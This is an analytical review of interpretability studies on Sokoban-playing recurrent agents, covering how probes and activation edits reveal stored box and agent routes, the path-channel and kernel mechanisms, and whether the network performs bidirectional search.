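The agent can solve this level in six moves along the top or ten along the bottom. The experimenter adds the vector for "never" to the squares marked `x`, and the vector for "down" to the square marked `v`, which is the first square of the long path. Both vectors come from the agent-direction probe, which in the Cambridge team's version predicts the direction in which the agent will step onto a square.

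In 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes start next to targets and the fourth can reach a target by a short or a long route. The team added the box-direction probe's "never" vector along the short route, and its vector for the long route's direction on the fourth box's starting square.

In both kinds of level, the team applied the "never" edits at every step, but applied the direction edit only until the agent stepped onto the marked square or pushed the box off it. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way, which it does not do without the edit. As a control, the team repeated the experiments with vectors from untrained, randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five probes, with standard deviations in brackets.

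| Layer edited | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

The trained vectors did better than the random ones in every column, but the random ones did surprisingly well on the agent's path. Results also varied widely between the random probes. At layer 3, their mean success rate was 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one of the five probes succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels.

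The design of the levels probably explains this. There are only two ways to the boxes, so anything that keeps the agent off the short path will send it along the long one. The experimenters put the same random vector on every square of the short path, at every step and in every level. A vector that happens to repel the agent will therefore work in almost every level, while most other vectors will fail in nearly all of them.

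The clearest result is for boxes at layer 3, where the trained vectors succeeded in 80.6% of levels and the random vectors in 4.1%. For boxes at layer 1, the gap between trained and random vectors is less than twice the standard deviation of the random results.

The standard deviations for the trained vectors are small because the five trained probes give nearly the same results. They don't measure how much the results would vary between levels. The 200 levels of each kind are 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide less evidence than 200 separate designs would.

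The 1×1 probe read box directions most accurately from layer 2, but editing them worked best at layer 3. This may be because layer 3 feeds the policy head directly, while an edit at a lower layer has to pass through further layers first.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the agent's plan after four steps of editing, and in their examples the probe read the long route from the network's memory. The arrows on the edited squares aren't evidence of a new plan, because the experimenters put them there. But they edited only the first square of the long route, so the network must have produced the remaining arrows itself. In these examples, the edit seems to have changed the plan as well as the next move.

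### The strength of the edit and the role of "never"

The Cambridge team also scaled the added vectors by different amounts and marked between zero and three squares of the long route. Very weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones worked less well than moderate ones. Marking more squares made weak edits more effective but strong edits less effective. The team suggests that strong edits push the activations too far from those the network normally produces.

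Bush and colleagues also left out the "never" edits, so that only the arrows on the long route remained. Success fell in both kinds of level, but much more for the agent's path than for the boxes. They conclude that the network plans the two differently, and that its choice of walking path depends more on which squares to avoid.

Much of the 98.8% success rate comes from closing the short path, and less from the arrow at the start of the long one. Closing a path is still control, since "never" is one of the probe's five labels. But it is easier than making the agent follow an arbitrary arrow, and random vectors can sometimes close a path too.

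### Edits in place of thinking time

The edits in the Shortcut levels made the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play better, on 200 "Cutoff" levels. These are the corridor levels in which the agent starts one square from the nearer box and must not push that box into the entrance. The agent solves none of them without thinking steps.

The team tried three edits, repeating each at every tick until the nearer box moved:

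- **Agent-Only** marks the corridor's entrance with the direction in which the agent would step into the corridor.
- **Box-Only** marks the nearer box's square with a direction that takes the box out of the way.
- **Agent-and-Box** does both.

With suitable edits and no thinking steps, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. The Agent-Only edit is the most interesting because it includes nothing about the box. It supplies in advance the last piece of the path that the network would otherwise build backwards from the far end of the corridor during thinking steps. If the agent then pushes the box aside, the network must have detected that the box and the path conflict.

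At layer 2, Agent-Only edits were highly successful, while Box-Only edits did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, Box-Only edits were much more successful than Agent-Only edits. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned routes at layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and updates the box routes at layer 3. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single family of levels.

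These levels are a stricter test than the Shortcut levels in one respect, because after an edit disrupts the bad plan, the agent still has to clear the entrance, place the far box and come back for the nearer one. But an edit that only delayed the first push could also help by giving the network time to plan, so the random vectors are an important control here too.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's reading

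Taufeeque and colleagues wanted a method that would work on ordinary difficult levels. Adding a fixed vector can change the probe's score too little or too much, depending on the starting score, so they chose a target score α and looked for the smallest change to the activations that would reach it. For original activations *h*, changed activations *h'* and a probe vector *p*, this means minimising $\lVert h' - h \rVert^2$ while keeping $h' \cdot p$ at α or above.

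Any movement at right angles to *p* leaves the score unchanged, so the shortest way to raise it is to move along *p* itself. Setting $h' = h + \lambda p$ and requiring a score of exactly α gives

$$(h + \lambda p)\cdot p = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\alpha - h \cdot p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}.$$

If the score is already high enough, the best change is none at all. The complete formula is therefore

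$$h' = h + p\,\frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $p = (2, 1)$, $h = (1, -1)$ and $\alpha = 6$, the score starts at $2 - 1 = 1$, which is 5 too low. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 5$, the formula adds $p$ once and gives $h' = (3, 0)$, which has a score of 6.

The Cambridge method's fixed addition would give the same answer here, but only because the shortfall happens to equal $\lVert p \rVert^2$. If the experimenter applied both methods again, the smallest edit would leave $(3, 0)$ unchanged, while the fixed addition would move it to $(5, 1)$, with a score of 11. Starting from $(-1, -3)$, which has a score of −5, the fixed addition would reach a score of only 0, while the smallest edit would move to $(3.4, -0.8)$ and reach 6.

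A direction probe has five scores for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues set the score for the direction they wanted to α and the other four to zero, so that the old direction would not interfere with the new one.

The edit is the smallest possible only for a given α. The team tried several values of α and kept the most effective, which was 30 for box directions. Under the usual logistic formula, a score of 30 against four zeros gives the other four answers a combined probability of less than one in a trillion. The edited memory therefore probably favours one answer far more strongly than the network's own memory does. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that high values of α could destabilise the agent and make it act at random.

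### Results on hard levels

The FAR.AI team applied this method to hard Boxoban levels. In each test, they edited the current square of the agent, a box or a target and checked whether the agent's behaviour changed as requested. Their average score is based on about 24,000 edits. They also report a "best-case" score, based on about 8,000 cases. For a box, a case counts as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions works without causing an obvious deadlock.

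The last column below gives $1 - (1-q)^3$, the expected best-case score if each of three attempts succeeded independently at the average rate *q*. This column is not from the paper.

| Edited label | Average | Best case | Three independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87.0% |
| Agent direction | 7.1% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13.2% |

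The best-case scores are close to what three tries would give by chance. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced this score because box edits seemed to fail when the requested push would cause a deadlock. The jump from 49.3% to 82.5% doesn't confirm that explanation, because edits that failed for unrelated reasons would produce a similar jump. The average better measures how reliably an experimenter can produce a particular direction.

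An agent choosing among its four moves at random would make a requested move 25% of the time, and at least one of three requested moves 58% of the time. The box edits had clearly higher success rates than these. The comparison is rough, and the paper reports no control with random vectors like the one in the Cambridge experiments.

The 49.3% may also be closer to the maximum possible score. A box with a wall on its left cannot be pushed left, and it cannot be pushed right because the wall is where the agent would need to stand. Hard levels contain many such boxes. The paper does not mention excluding impossible requests. If the team included them, even a perfect edit would have scored well below 100%.

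The probes for the next box and the next target both predict well above chance, yet editing the activations they read produced the requested change only about 5% of the time. The network may store the order of the boxes in a form that these edits do not change, or it may compute the order from other parts of its memory and never use the activations that the probes read.

### Comparing 98.8% with 7.1%

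The two results for agent directions come from very different experiments.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | built by hand, with two ways to the boxes | hard Boxoban levels |
| Squares edited | the whole short path and the start of the long one | the agent's current square |
| Repetition | "never" edits at every step | each time step tested separately |
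| Numbers edited per square | 32, from one layer | 192, from three layers |
| Requested behaviour | a longer route that still solves the level | a different direction from the current square |
| Success | solving the level the long way | the requested change of action |
| Agent label | direction of entry | direction of exit |
| Result | 90.1–98.8% | 7.1% |

The requested behaviour is probably one of the most important differences. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the experimenters ask for a sensible alternative that takes a few extra steps. In a hard level, a different direction may lead into a wall or away from the box the agent is about to push. The rest of the network's memory then still contains a plan that conflicts with the new direction.

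The result also depends on whether the agent is pushing a box. In an Agent-Shortcut level, the agent chooses its path while walking freely, but the hard-level test also includes moments when it is pushing. In their later paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues report that the channels for the agent's movement affect its actions only when it is not pushing. A test that mixes both situations will therefore understate the influence of the stored walking path.

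The FAR.AI team also showed that its agent can respond to agent-direction edits. They used the hand-built level in which the agent, left alone, wastes six steps between two equally good paths to a single box. When the team wrote arrows along the right-hand path on the first step, the agent followed that path. It went left without the wasted steps when they wrote the arrows along the left-hand path instead.

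Taufeeque and colleagues used their agent-direction probe for this, with the same exit label as on the hard levels, so neither the label nor something unusual about their agent can fully explain the 7.1%. The type of level and the number of squares edited are more likely causes. However, this is only one level, and a small intervention should be enough to decide between two equally long paths, whereas the Cambridge edits had to overcome a preference for the shorter path.

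Part of the low score also comes from the probe itself. In the later FAR.AI paper, editing individual channels got the agent to make a different requested move in 53.2% of cases, compared with a best-case score of 20.7% for the probe. The paper argues that the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with future moves. It also found that many channels store a square's direction one or two squares away from the matching position, so an edit at that position may miss part of what the network uses.

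No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. An obvious next step would be to try each team's edits on the other's levels. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their more precise method is necessary to see effects on hard levels, but they don't report the Cambridge method's success rate on those levels.

For boxes, the two teams' results conflict much less. Bush and colleagues succeeded in 56.2% to 80.6% of levels, depending on the layer. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square on harder levels and got the requested direction about half the time. They conclude that the agent prioritizes the box routes and uses its stored walking path as secondary guidance. This would explain why walking edits work best when the box routes don't determine the walking path.

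### States that the network never reaches by itself

An edit can succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common editing methods push activations outside the range that a network normally produces. This is harmless if the difference does not affect later computation, but it can also produce the predicted behaviour by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which edits succeed for the right reason, so success alone does not show that an edit worked through the network's normal mechanism.

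In an Agent-Shortcut level, repeated "never" vectors might make the short path look like a row of walls. The agent would then take the long path because the short one appeared blocked, even if it didn't use the "never" label for planning. This is a realistic concern because some random vectors also succeeded.

This is less of a concern for the Cutoff levels, because an entrance that looked blocked would not lead the agent to push the box aside and walk in. The arrows that appeared on unedited squares in the Shortcut levels also suggest that the network processed the edit as part of a route. Both results make a hidden pathway less likely, though neither rules one out.

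A better check would use activations that the network produced itself. An experimenter could block the short path with a real wall, record the network's memory after the agent planned the long route, and copy only the activations for that route's squares into the network's memory on the original level. Each copied square would hold ordinary values, although the combination might still be unusual. If the agent then followed the long route, the size of the edit could no longer explain the result.

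### Deadlocks, and what happens when the edits stop

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their box edits seemed to work only when the requested push would not cause an obvious deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to come away from the wall to reach its target.

These cases count against the decoded plan under the strict two-part test, because the agent does not follow the direction the probe reads. They could count in its favour under Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, since a planner should reject a step with bad consequences. The agent might store a direction and also have some process that checks it.

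The FAR.AI team itself raises a simpler explanation. They edited only the current square, so the memory still held the old route everywhere else. The new arrow might have failed because nothing around it continued the route, without the network evaluating anything. But the same mismatch arises when the requested push is harmless, so it cannot be the whole explanation if edits that cause deadlocks fail much more often than harmless ones. The paper describes this pattern but does not give the two failure rates.

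Taufeeque and colleagues report that once the edits stop, the agent also usually abandons an imposed plan that is worse than its own. In a nearly empty level, they used box-direction edits to dictate the first four steps, and the agent followed them. When the edits stopped at the fifth step, the agent worked out a simpler route and took it.

This is evidence that the stored route is not a fixed programme that the agent carries out to the end. It fits a planner that keeps revising its route to suit the board, and Bush and colleagues accept replacing a poor plan with a better one as one sign of evaluation. It would also fit an agent whose next move depends mainly on the stored arrow at its current position and only slightly on the arrows further ahead.

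FAR.AI's scores on hard levels cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because the team edited only current squares. The scores show that the stored box directions influence what happens next, but not that a direction stored for a push 50 steps away already has an effect. The evidence for more distant squares comes from simpler levels. In the two-path level, arrows written on the first step determined the whole walk, and in the Cutoff levels, an arrow at the corridor's entrance changed what the agent did with the box in front of it.

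A more demanding test would use a hard level with two equally short solutions. Researchers would edit the agent's memory once, at the start, to insert the complete box routes of the solution it had not chosen. The number of pushes the agent then made along those routes would measure how far ahead the stored plan controls its actions.

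## How the network builds its plan, and whether it searches

A probe that reads the network's memory after every tick, instead of once per move, can show a plan forming. Bush and colleagues decoded the box directions over the first six ticks on some levels, and at the end of each of the first six moves on others. They drew the results as arrows on the board.

In these pictures, some routes start at a box and grow towards a target, while others start at a target and grow backwards until they reach a box. In one level, a route grew back from the lower-right target between the first and fifth ticks and ended at the lower-right box. In another, a route growing out from a box joined one that had grown back from a target. Several routes can grow during the same tick.

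Computer scientists call this approach bidirectional search, and it can save a lot of work. If every position allows three sensible continuations, a search ten moves deep has to consider up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences. Two searches that meet in the middle consider only $2 \times 3^5 = 486$. The DRC updates the whole board at once, so it saves time instead, because a route that grows from both ends is complete in about half as many updates. Sokoban suits the method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. In many other environments it is unclear where a backward search should begin, which may be why few reinforcement-learning agents use one.

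### Routes that disappear

In one of the Cambridge levels, the shortest route for the upper-left box runs down into a corridor and then right, to the target in the middle. The probe decodes this route after the first tick. That route would fail because the box would block the corridor as soon as it entered. The agent could then never get to the left of the box to push it right, or reach another box and target. Over the next few ticks, the probe's arrows through the corridor disappear, and a longer route that avoids the corridor and lets the agent solve the level replaces them.

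Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, which their definition of planning requires. In each of the five example levels they show, the first route needs a push that the agent cannot make, usually because it cannot reach the side of the box it would have to push from.

Five more levels show a conflict between boxes. In one, the decoded routes for two boxes lead to the same target during the first three ticks. One of these boxes cannot reach any other target. During the fourth and fifth ticks, the other box's route switches to a different target, so the network's memory seems to reflect that a target holds only one box. At least in FAR.AI's agent, such conflicts are not always resolved. In one training level, the agent keeps pushing two boxes onto the same target in turn.

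All of these levels are handmade, with layouts that make the plans easy to see, and the team decoded different layers in different examples. The pictures show that routes can grow, disappear and switch targets, but nobody has counted how often this happens on ordinary levels. Bush and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative.

### Boards unlike those in training

The Cambridge team also decoded plans on boards that the agent never met in training, again with five handmade levels of each kind.

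The first kind of level had no agent on the board, so the network could not move anything. The probe still decoded routes that connected boxes to targets. The network therefore doesn't need to start from the agent's position to find routes for the boxes. In some of these levels, however, the plan disappeared after many steps, and the team cannot explain why.

Levels with five or six boxes instead of four also produced routes from boxes to targets.

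In the remaining levels, the experimenters changed the board during the episode. When they added a wall across an obvious route after the first step, a new route replaced the old one in all five levels. When they removed a wall, opening a shorter route, the plan switched to the shorter route in three levels and kept the longer one in two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop looking for better ones.

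Adding a wall blocks the stored route, while removing one leaves the route usable but longer than necessary. A network that only repaired broken routes would adapt to the added wall but not to the removed one. The three levels in which the plan improved suggest that the network sometimes does more than repair broken routes.

### Channels that stand for directions

The pictures show routes growing, but not why. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the weights of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3). They described this work in *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of the paper they later renamed *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

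They began with the hidden state, the output numbers that each layer passes on. It has 32 channels in each of three layers, and each channel can be drawn as a picture of the board. The team inspected all 96 and sorted them by what they seemed to represent:

| Group | Channels | High activation on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
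| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | a mixture of several directions |
| Next action, at the agent | 4 | the agent's next move |
| Next action, whole board | 4 | the same, copied to every square |
| Entity | 8 | mostly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | unclear |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. The probes in both earlier studies added up evidence from several channels like these.

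Each direction has several channels, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent the steps from about 10 to 50. This lets the network store more than one direction for the same square, which it could not do with a single arrow per square. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the short-term "right" channel and the long-term "down" channel can both be active there. Until the agent makes the first push, the "right" channel blocks the short-term "down" channel. After that push, the block disappears and the second direction moves from long-term to short-term storage.

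The short-term box channels predict movements up to 10 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. AUC is the chance that a square where the movement will happen has a higher activation than one where it won't. Together, the path channels reach the same level up to 50 steps ahead. These figures can't be compared with the probes' F1 scores, because AUC can be high even when F1 is low if most squares have the label "never".

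The team also checked its labels by regressing each channel's activations on the current contents of the board and the agent's later behaviour. The correlations were 66.4% for box-movement channels and 50.8% for agent-movement channels. The paper reports that correlations were below 20% for every channel when the current board was the only input. This is hard to believe for channels that mark targets, since the positions of empty targets were among the inputs. For the movement channels, it suggests that they represent more than the current state of the board.

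### Testing the channels

If the plan is in the path channels, erasing their memory should hurt the agent more than erasing the memory of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues took one group of channels at a time and replaced its remembered values with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with a blank memory. The channels could therefore still hold what the network computed from that board, but nothing older.

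This treatment lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6% when applied to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when applied to the other 37. Applying it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the original solve rate. Either way, the agent still solved between a fifth and a third of the medium levels without any long-standing memory of its routes.

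The team also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different action. These edits worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels, and in 98.9% and 99.7% for the two next-action groups. Probe-based edits of box directions had a best-case score of 82.5%. The gap between 82.5% and 86.3% is small enough to be due to chance, and the two experiments probably used levels of different difficulty. Reading individual channels helped much more with the agent's own path.

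The Cambridge decoding and editing experiments both used the cell state, not the hidden state. In FAR.AI's network, the cell state matters less than the hidden state from one step to the next. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step lowered performance by about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the agent unable to solve any level. This does not conflict with the Cambridge results, because the network computes each new hidden state from the cell state, so an edit to the cell state quickly affects the hidden state.

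### Single channels and sparse autoencoders

The clear meanings of single channels make this network easier to study. When channels lack such meanings, as they do in many networks, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature has one meaning even if the original channels do not.

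In FAR.AI's probe study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 32 hidden-state channels at each square, with dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 features. For the four possible next actions, the best features they found scored 5.9 F1 points lower on average than the best single channels. One channel predicted a move to the left with an F1 of 85.1%, against 76.2% for the autoencoder's feature. The autoencoder did slightly better on target positions, with 98.0% against 97.8%. Linear probes using every channel did about as well as single channels.

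The team looked for meaningful features by eye and may have missed better ones, but an autoencoder had little left to separate. One likely reason is that the LSTM's gates multiply each channel separately, so training can control a direction more easily if it has its own channel.

The path-channel paper later found that the four channels in this comparison copy the next action to every square of the board. This explains why the earlier probes could read the agent's next move from any single square, even one far from the agent.

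### How a route grows

A convolution's kernel is the small grid of weights through which one channel affects another. The encoder has no nonlinear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could merge its kernels with those of the memory layers. The resulting 9×9 kernels show directly how the board affects each channel.

These kernels produce the first pieces of a route directly from the picture of the board, before any recurrent computation. In a first-layer channel for pushing down, for example, they activate squares below a box and above a target.

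Other kernels, which the team calls plan extension kernels, make the pieces longer. If a square is active in the "right" channel, a forward kernel activates the square to its right, and a backward kernel activates the square to its left. In the simplified sketch below, the target is marked `.` and the box stands on the leftmost square, under the first arrow.

```
  start           >  -  -  -  -  >  .
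  one update      >  >  -  -  >  >  .
  two updates     >  >  >  >  >  >  .
```

The same route would take five updates if it grew only from the box. The network keeps no list of unfinished routes, and it needs no special step to join them, because two pieces become one when their squares touch.

Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route go round a corner. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls, boxes and targets stop it by adding negative activation on the squares where the route should end. Without this, the straight kernels would extend a route past its target.

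Taufeeque and colleagues compare these kernels to a transition model because the kernels encode where a push takes a box. The model is incomplete, since it deals with each box separately and does not produce the whole board that would result from a move.

### Dead ends

The same kernels can also remove a route, because they spread negative activation along it as well as positive. A wall at one end can therefore weaken the activation of the route's squares one after another, starting from that end.

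The team followed this process on a 20×20 level. A route growing back from the target reached a fork, where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the straight kernels are stronger. Further on, it turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative activation at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it at the fork. The other branch then became active and eventually connected with the route growing from the box.

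To test this explanation, the experimenters changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones. The network then kept the blocked branch, and its stored route went through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on 512 levels. They looked for squares on a route whose activation fell by more than half in one step, after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels. They suggest that short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions, but they did not separate these cases.

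The edit removes a negative influence but also adds a positive one. The extension kernels would carry the added activation to the next square, which might stay active for that reason alone. Setting the neighbour to zero would be a better test of whether the negative activation had caused the fall.

### Competing routes

When a box has two equally short routes, the network must choose one. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where the box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were visible in the path channels by the second tick, and the "down" and "right" channels were about equally active on the box's own square. By the end of the second step, only one route remained.

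The short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so a slightly stronger channel gradually suppresses the rest. In this level, the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does, which breaks the tie. When the experimenters set the weights between these two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so they can store a direction for later.

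The network does not always keep the shortest route. In another level, one route to the target was 13 squares long and the other 7. The team wrote both into the network's memory at the start, each with two squares missing. Both reached the target, and the network kept the longer one, which arrived with a higher activation. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one.

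The network can usually find short routes without storing their length, because a shorter route has fewer squares to fill. Routes normally start growing at the same time, so the shorter one connects first and suppresses its rivals. The experimenters removed that advantage by giving the longer route a head start.

The same mechanism may explain why the plan did not change in the two Cambridge levels after a wall was removed. By then, the longer route may already have connected and suppressed any alternative. That would match Bush and colleagues' idea of a completed route, but the explanation is based on a different trained agent, and no one has tested it on those levels.

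### From a route to a move

To push a box down, the agent stands on the square above it, so the network copies the box's "down" arrows into the agent's "down" channel, one square higher. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path to the box.

The network then picks one move from this longer path. The first group of next-action channels combines the agent and box channels so that only the arrow on the agent's current square stands out. The second group takes the maximum over the board and copies it to every square, where the final layers read it. After the move, the encoder detects the agent and boxes in their new positions and cancels the arrow the agent just followed, leaving the rest of the route in memory.

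### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They could not label 21 of the channels. In one table they call these channels not very useful, but in the text they write that the channels sometimes matter, especially on difficult levels. They suspect that these channels contain rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken particular routes.

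Several behaviours are also unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and then returns to the first to save walking, but the team does not know how the network determines when to switch. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, though only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can for no apparent reason change which route the network chooses.

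The account also leaves the most impressive Cambridge examples largely unexplained. A wall that blocks a route is a local obstacle, and the kernels can respond to it directly. In the corridor example, however, every square of the first route was open, and the route failed because the box would have cut the agent off. The path-channel paper does not trace how the network detects this, or how it switches a box to another target when two routes lead to the same one.

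The first version of the paper analysed a single trained network. The revised version adds an appendix on four more training runs.

### The dispute over search

Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent has learned a parallel form of bidirectional search, and that it evaluates the routes it finds. In FAR.AI's probe study, by contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues found that their own DRC(3,3) had a plan, but concluded with low confidence that it probably did not search explicitly. They saw its plans change, but found no sign that it held several plans at once or compared their values. The weak correlation with A*'s effort also counted slightly against search.

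The path-channel paper then agreed with the Cambridge team, describing the network as performing bidirectional search. Its four authors had also worked on the probe study, so the disagreement is partly between earlier and later work by the same researchers.

FAR.AI's definition of search requires rival plans and a choice between them based on their predicted outcomes. The evidence for rival plans is now good. In the level with two equal routes, both were active at once and the network kept one. The probe study could easily have missed such a case, because its direction probe outputs only one direction per square. If "down" and "right" are almost equally active where a box stands, the probe outputs only the stronger.

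The evidence about evaluation is less clear. To look for evaluation, the probe study trained value probes to predict the value head's estimate of the reward still to come. Probes given a layer's activations for the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in this estimate. Probes given only the activations for a single square explained 41.0% to 79.2%, depending on the layer. The team found no sign in the single-square predictions that different routes had different values.

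This was a weak test. The value head gives one number for the whole position, so every square had the same target during the probe's training, whether it was on the chosen route or a rejected one. The probe was therefore not trained to tell the two apart. It was also a probe for expected reward, while the later work found that routes compete through activations that do not measure reward in this way.

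Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these activations are themselves analogous to a value function. They spread information about success or failure along a route, and the network selects the strongest route. The analogy fits how the network handles feasibility, since a route that runs into a wall loses strength and one that reaches a target gains it. But a value function for this game should also rank a 7-square route above a 13-square one, and the network chose the 13-square route when both connected at the same time.

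The change of title reflects this difficulty. The first version's subtitle reported finding "a transition model and value function", even though the text mostly drew analogies to them. The new title mentions only the channels and kernels. The revised paper still describes the algorithm as bidirectional search and presents the kernels as part of a transition model, but it is more cautious about the value function.

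Whether the network searches matters beyond terminology, because the first version also presents it as a mesa-optimizer, which in AI safety research means a trained system that pursues its own goals through internal reasoning. For that claim to hold, something inside the network must rank outcomes. A preference for whichever route connects first, with blocked routes losing strength, is only a minimal form of such a ranking.

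Under FAR.AI's definition of search, which allows partial plans and rough evaluation, the network does search for a route for each box. It extends candidate pieces of the route from both ends, drops those that fail and lets the rest compete. There is much less evidence that it searches over solutions to the whole level, which would require holding two complete plans for placing all four boxes, including their order, and comparing the outcomes. In the Cambridge pictures, routes for different boxes adjust to one another, which could come from such a comparison or from many local corrections. The weights analysed so far explain only the competition between routes for the same box.

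## Other networks, larger levels and a second game

Nearly all the results so far come from DRC(3,3) networks playing 10×10 levels with four boxes. Both teams also examined other networks, and each extended its methods beyond these levels in a different way.

In their paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues also studied four more DRC(3,3) networks, each trained from a different random start. They used a program that labels each channel by how well it predicts later moves. On the network they had sorted by hand, the program's box and agent labels matched theirs with an F1 of 73.7%. The program found 38 box and agent channels in that network and between 28 and 36 in each of the others. All five networks had short-term and long-term channels, and kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards. The weights through which competing directions suppress each other were clear in most of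 the networks.

### One layer or nine

DRC(1,1) has a single memory layer and runs it once per move. It plays much worse than DRC(3,3). In the solve rates below, the arrows show the effect of six thinking steps.

| Network | Unfiltered | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99.3% → 99.7% | 76.6% → 81.3% | 42.8% → 49.7% |
| DRC(1,1) | 89.4% → 92.6% | 28.1% → 33.9% | 7.8% → 9.8% |
| ResNet (no memory) | 97.9% | 59.4% | 26.2% |

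On medium levels, DRC(1,1) gains more percentage points from thinking than DRC(3,3), but it also has far more failures to correct. Its net gain is about 8% of the medium levels it fails, compared with 20% for DRC(3,3). This is unsurprising, because six thinking steps give DRC(1,1) only six more layers of computation, while DRC(3,3) gets 54. Even with six thinking steps, DRC(1,1) performs seven layers in sequence before its first move, fewer than DRC(3,3) performs without thinking.

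Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on DRC(1,1) and got an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels. The probe for DRC(3,3) did better on hard levels, though it had access to three layers instead of one. The DRC(1,1) probe predicted near-future pushes well and distant ones less well. During thinking steps, the probe's F1 and the length of the decoded routes both rose. Unlike with DRC(3,3), however, the levels that DRC(1,1) solved only after more thinking did not have longer solutions on average. The extra time apparently improves DRC(1,1)'s short plans without letting it make long ones.

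DRC(1,1) also paces at the start of levels, and thinking steps removed about 60% of its cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). The team infers that a larger share of its cycles are accidental. But each thinking step gives DRC(1,1) only a ninth as many layers of computation, so some of the remaining cycles may still be useful. The network may also be weaker than the architecture allows, because FAR.AI's training runs for DRC(1,1) were unstable and did not match the 2019 learning curve, whereas those for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet matched it.

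The Cambridge team trained two networks that, like DRC(3,3), perform nine layers of computation per move. DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once. After 100 million training steps, DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, DRC(1,9) solved another 0.8% of medium levels and DRC(9,1) another 5.3%. If the team used 1,000 medium levels, as it did for its training snapshots, the gain for DRC(1,9) is eight levels and could easily be due to chance.

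In both networks, probes read box and agent directions much better from the memory than from the raw board, and their scores rose during thinking steps. In DRC(9,1), box directions were clear only in layers 6 to 8, and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. This fits the team's idea that the network computes the box routes before the agent's path.

Probe-based edits also redirected both agents in the Shortcut levels, though for DRC(9,1) the team had to make the added vectors four times as large. Box edits in DRC(9,1) worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. The team suggests that the network stores the box routes in several layers but changes them in only one.

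### Plans without memory

A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of convolutional blocks, each of which adds its result to its input. It keeps no memory between moves, so it chooses each move from the current board alone. FAR.AI's ResNet has nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many as DRC(3,3).

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on activations from all nine blocks together, and it reached an F1 of 84.5% on medium levels. It predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps in advance, compared with at least 90% for DRC(3,3). When they probed each layer separately, the best score was only 63.9%, so different layers may compute different parts of the plan. However, the combined probe received 1,024 numbers per square, while the DRC(3,3) probe received 192, so the combined probe had more scope to compute the answer itself.

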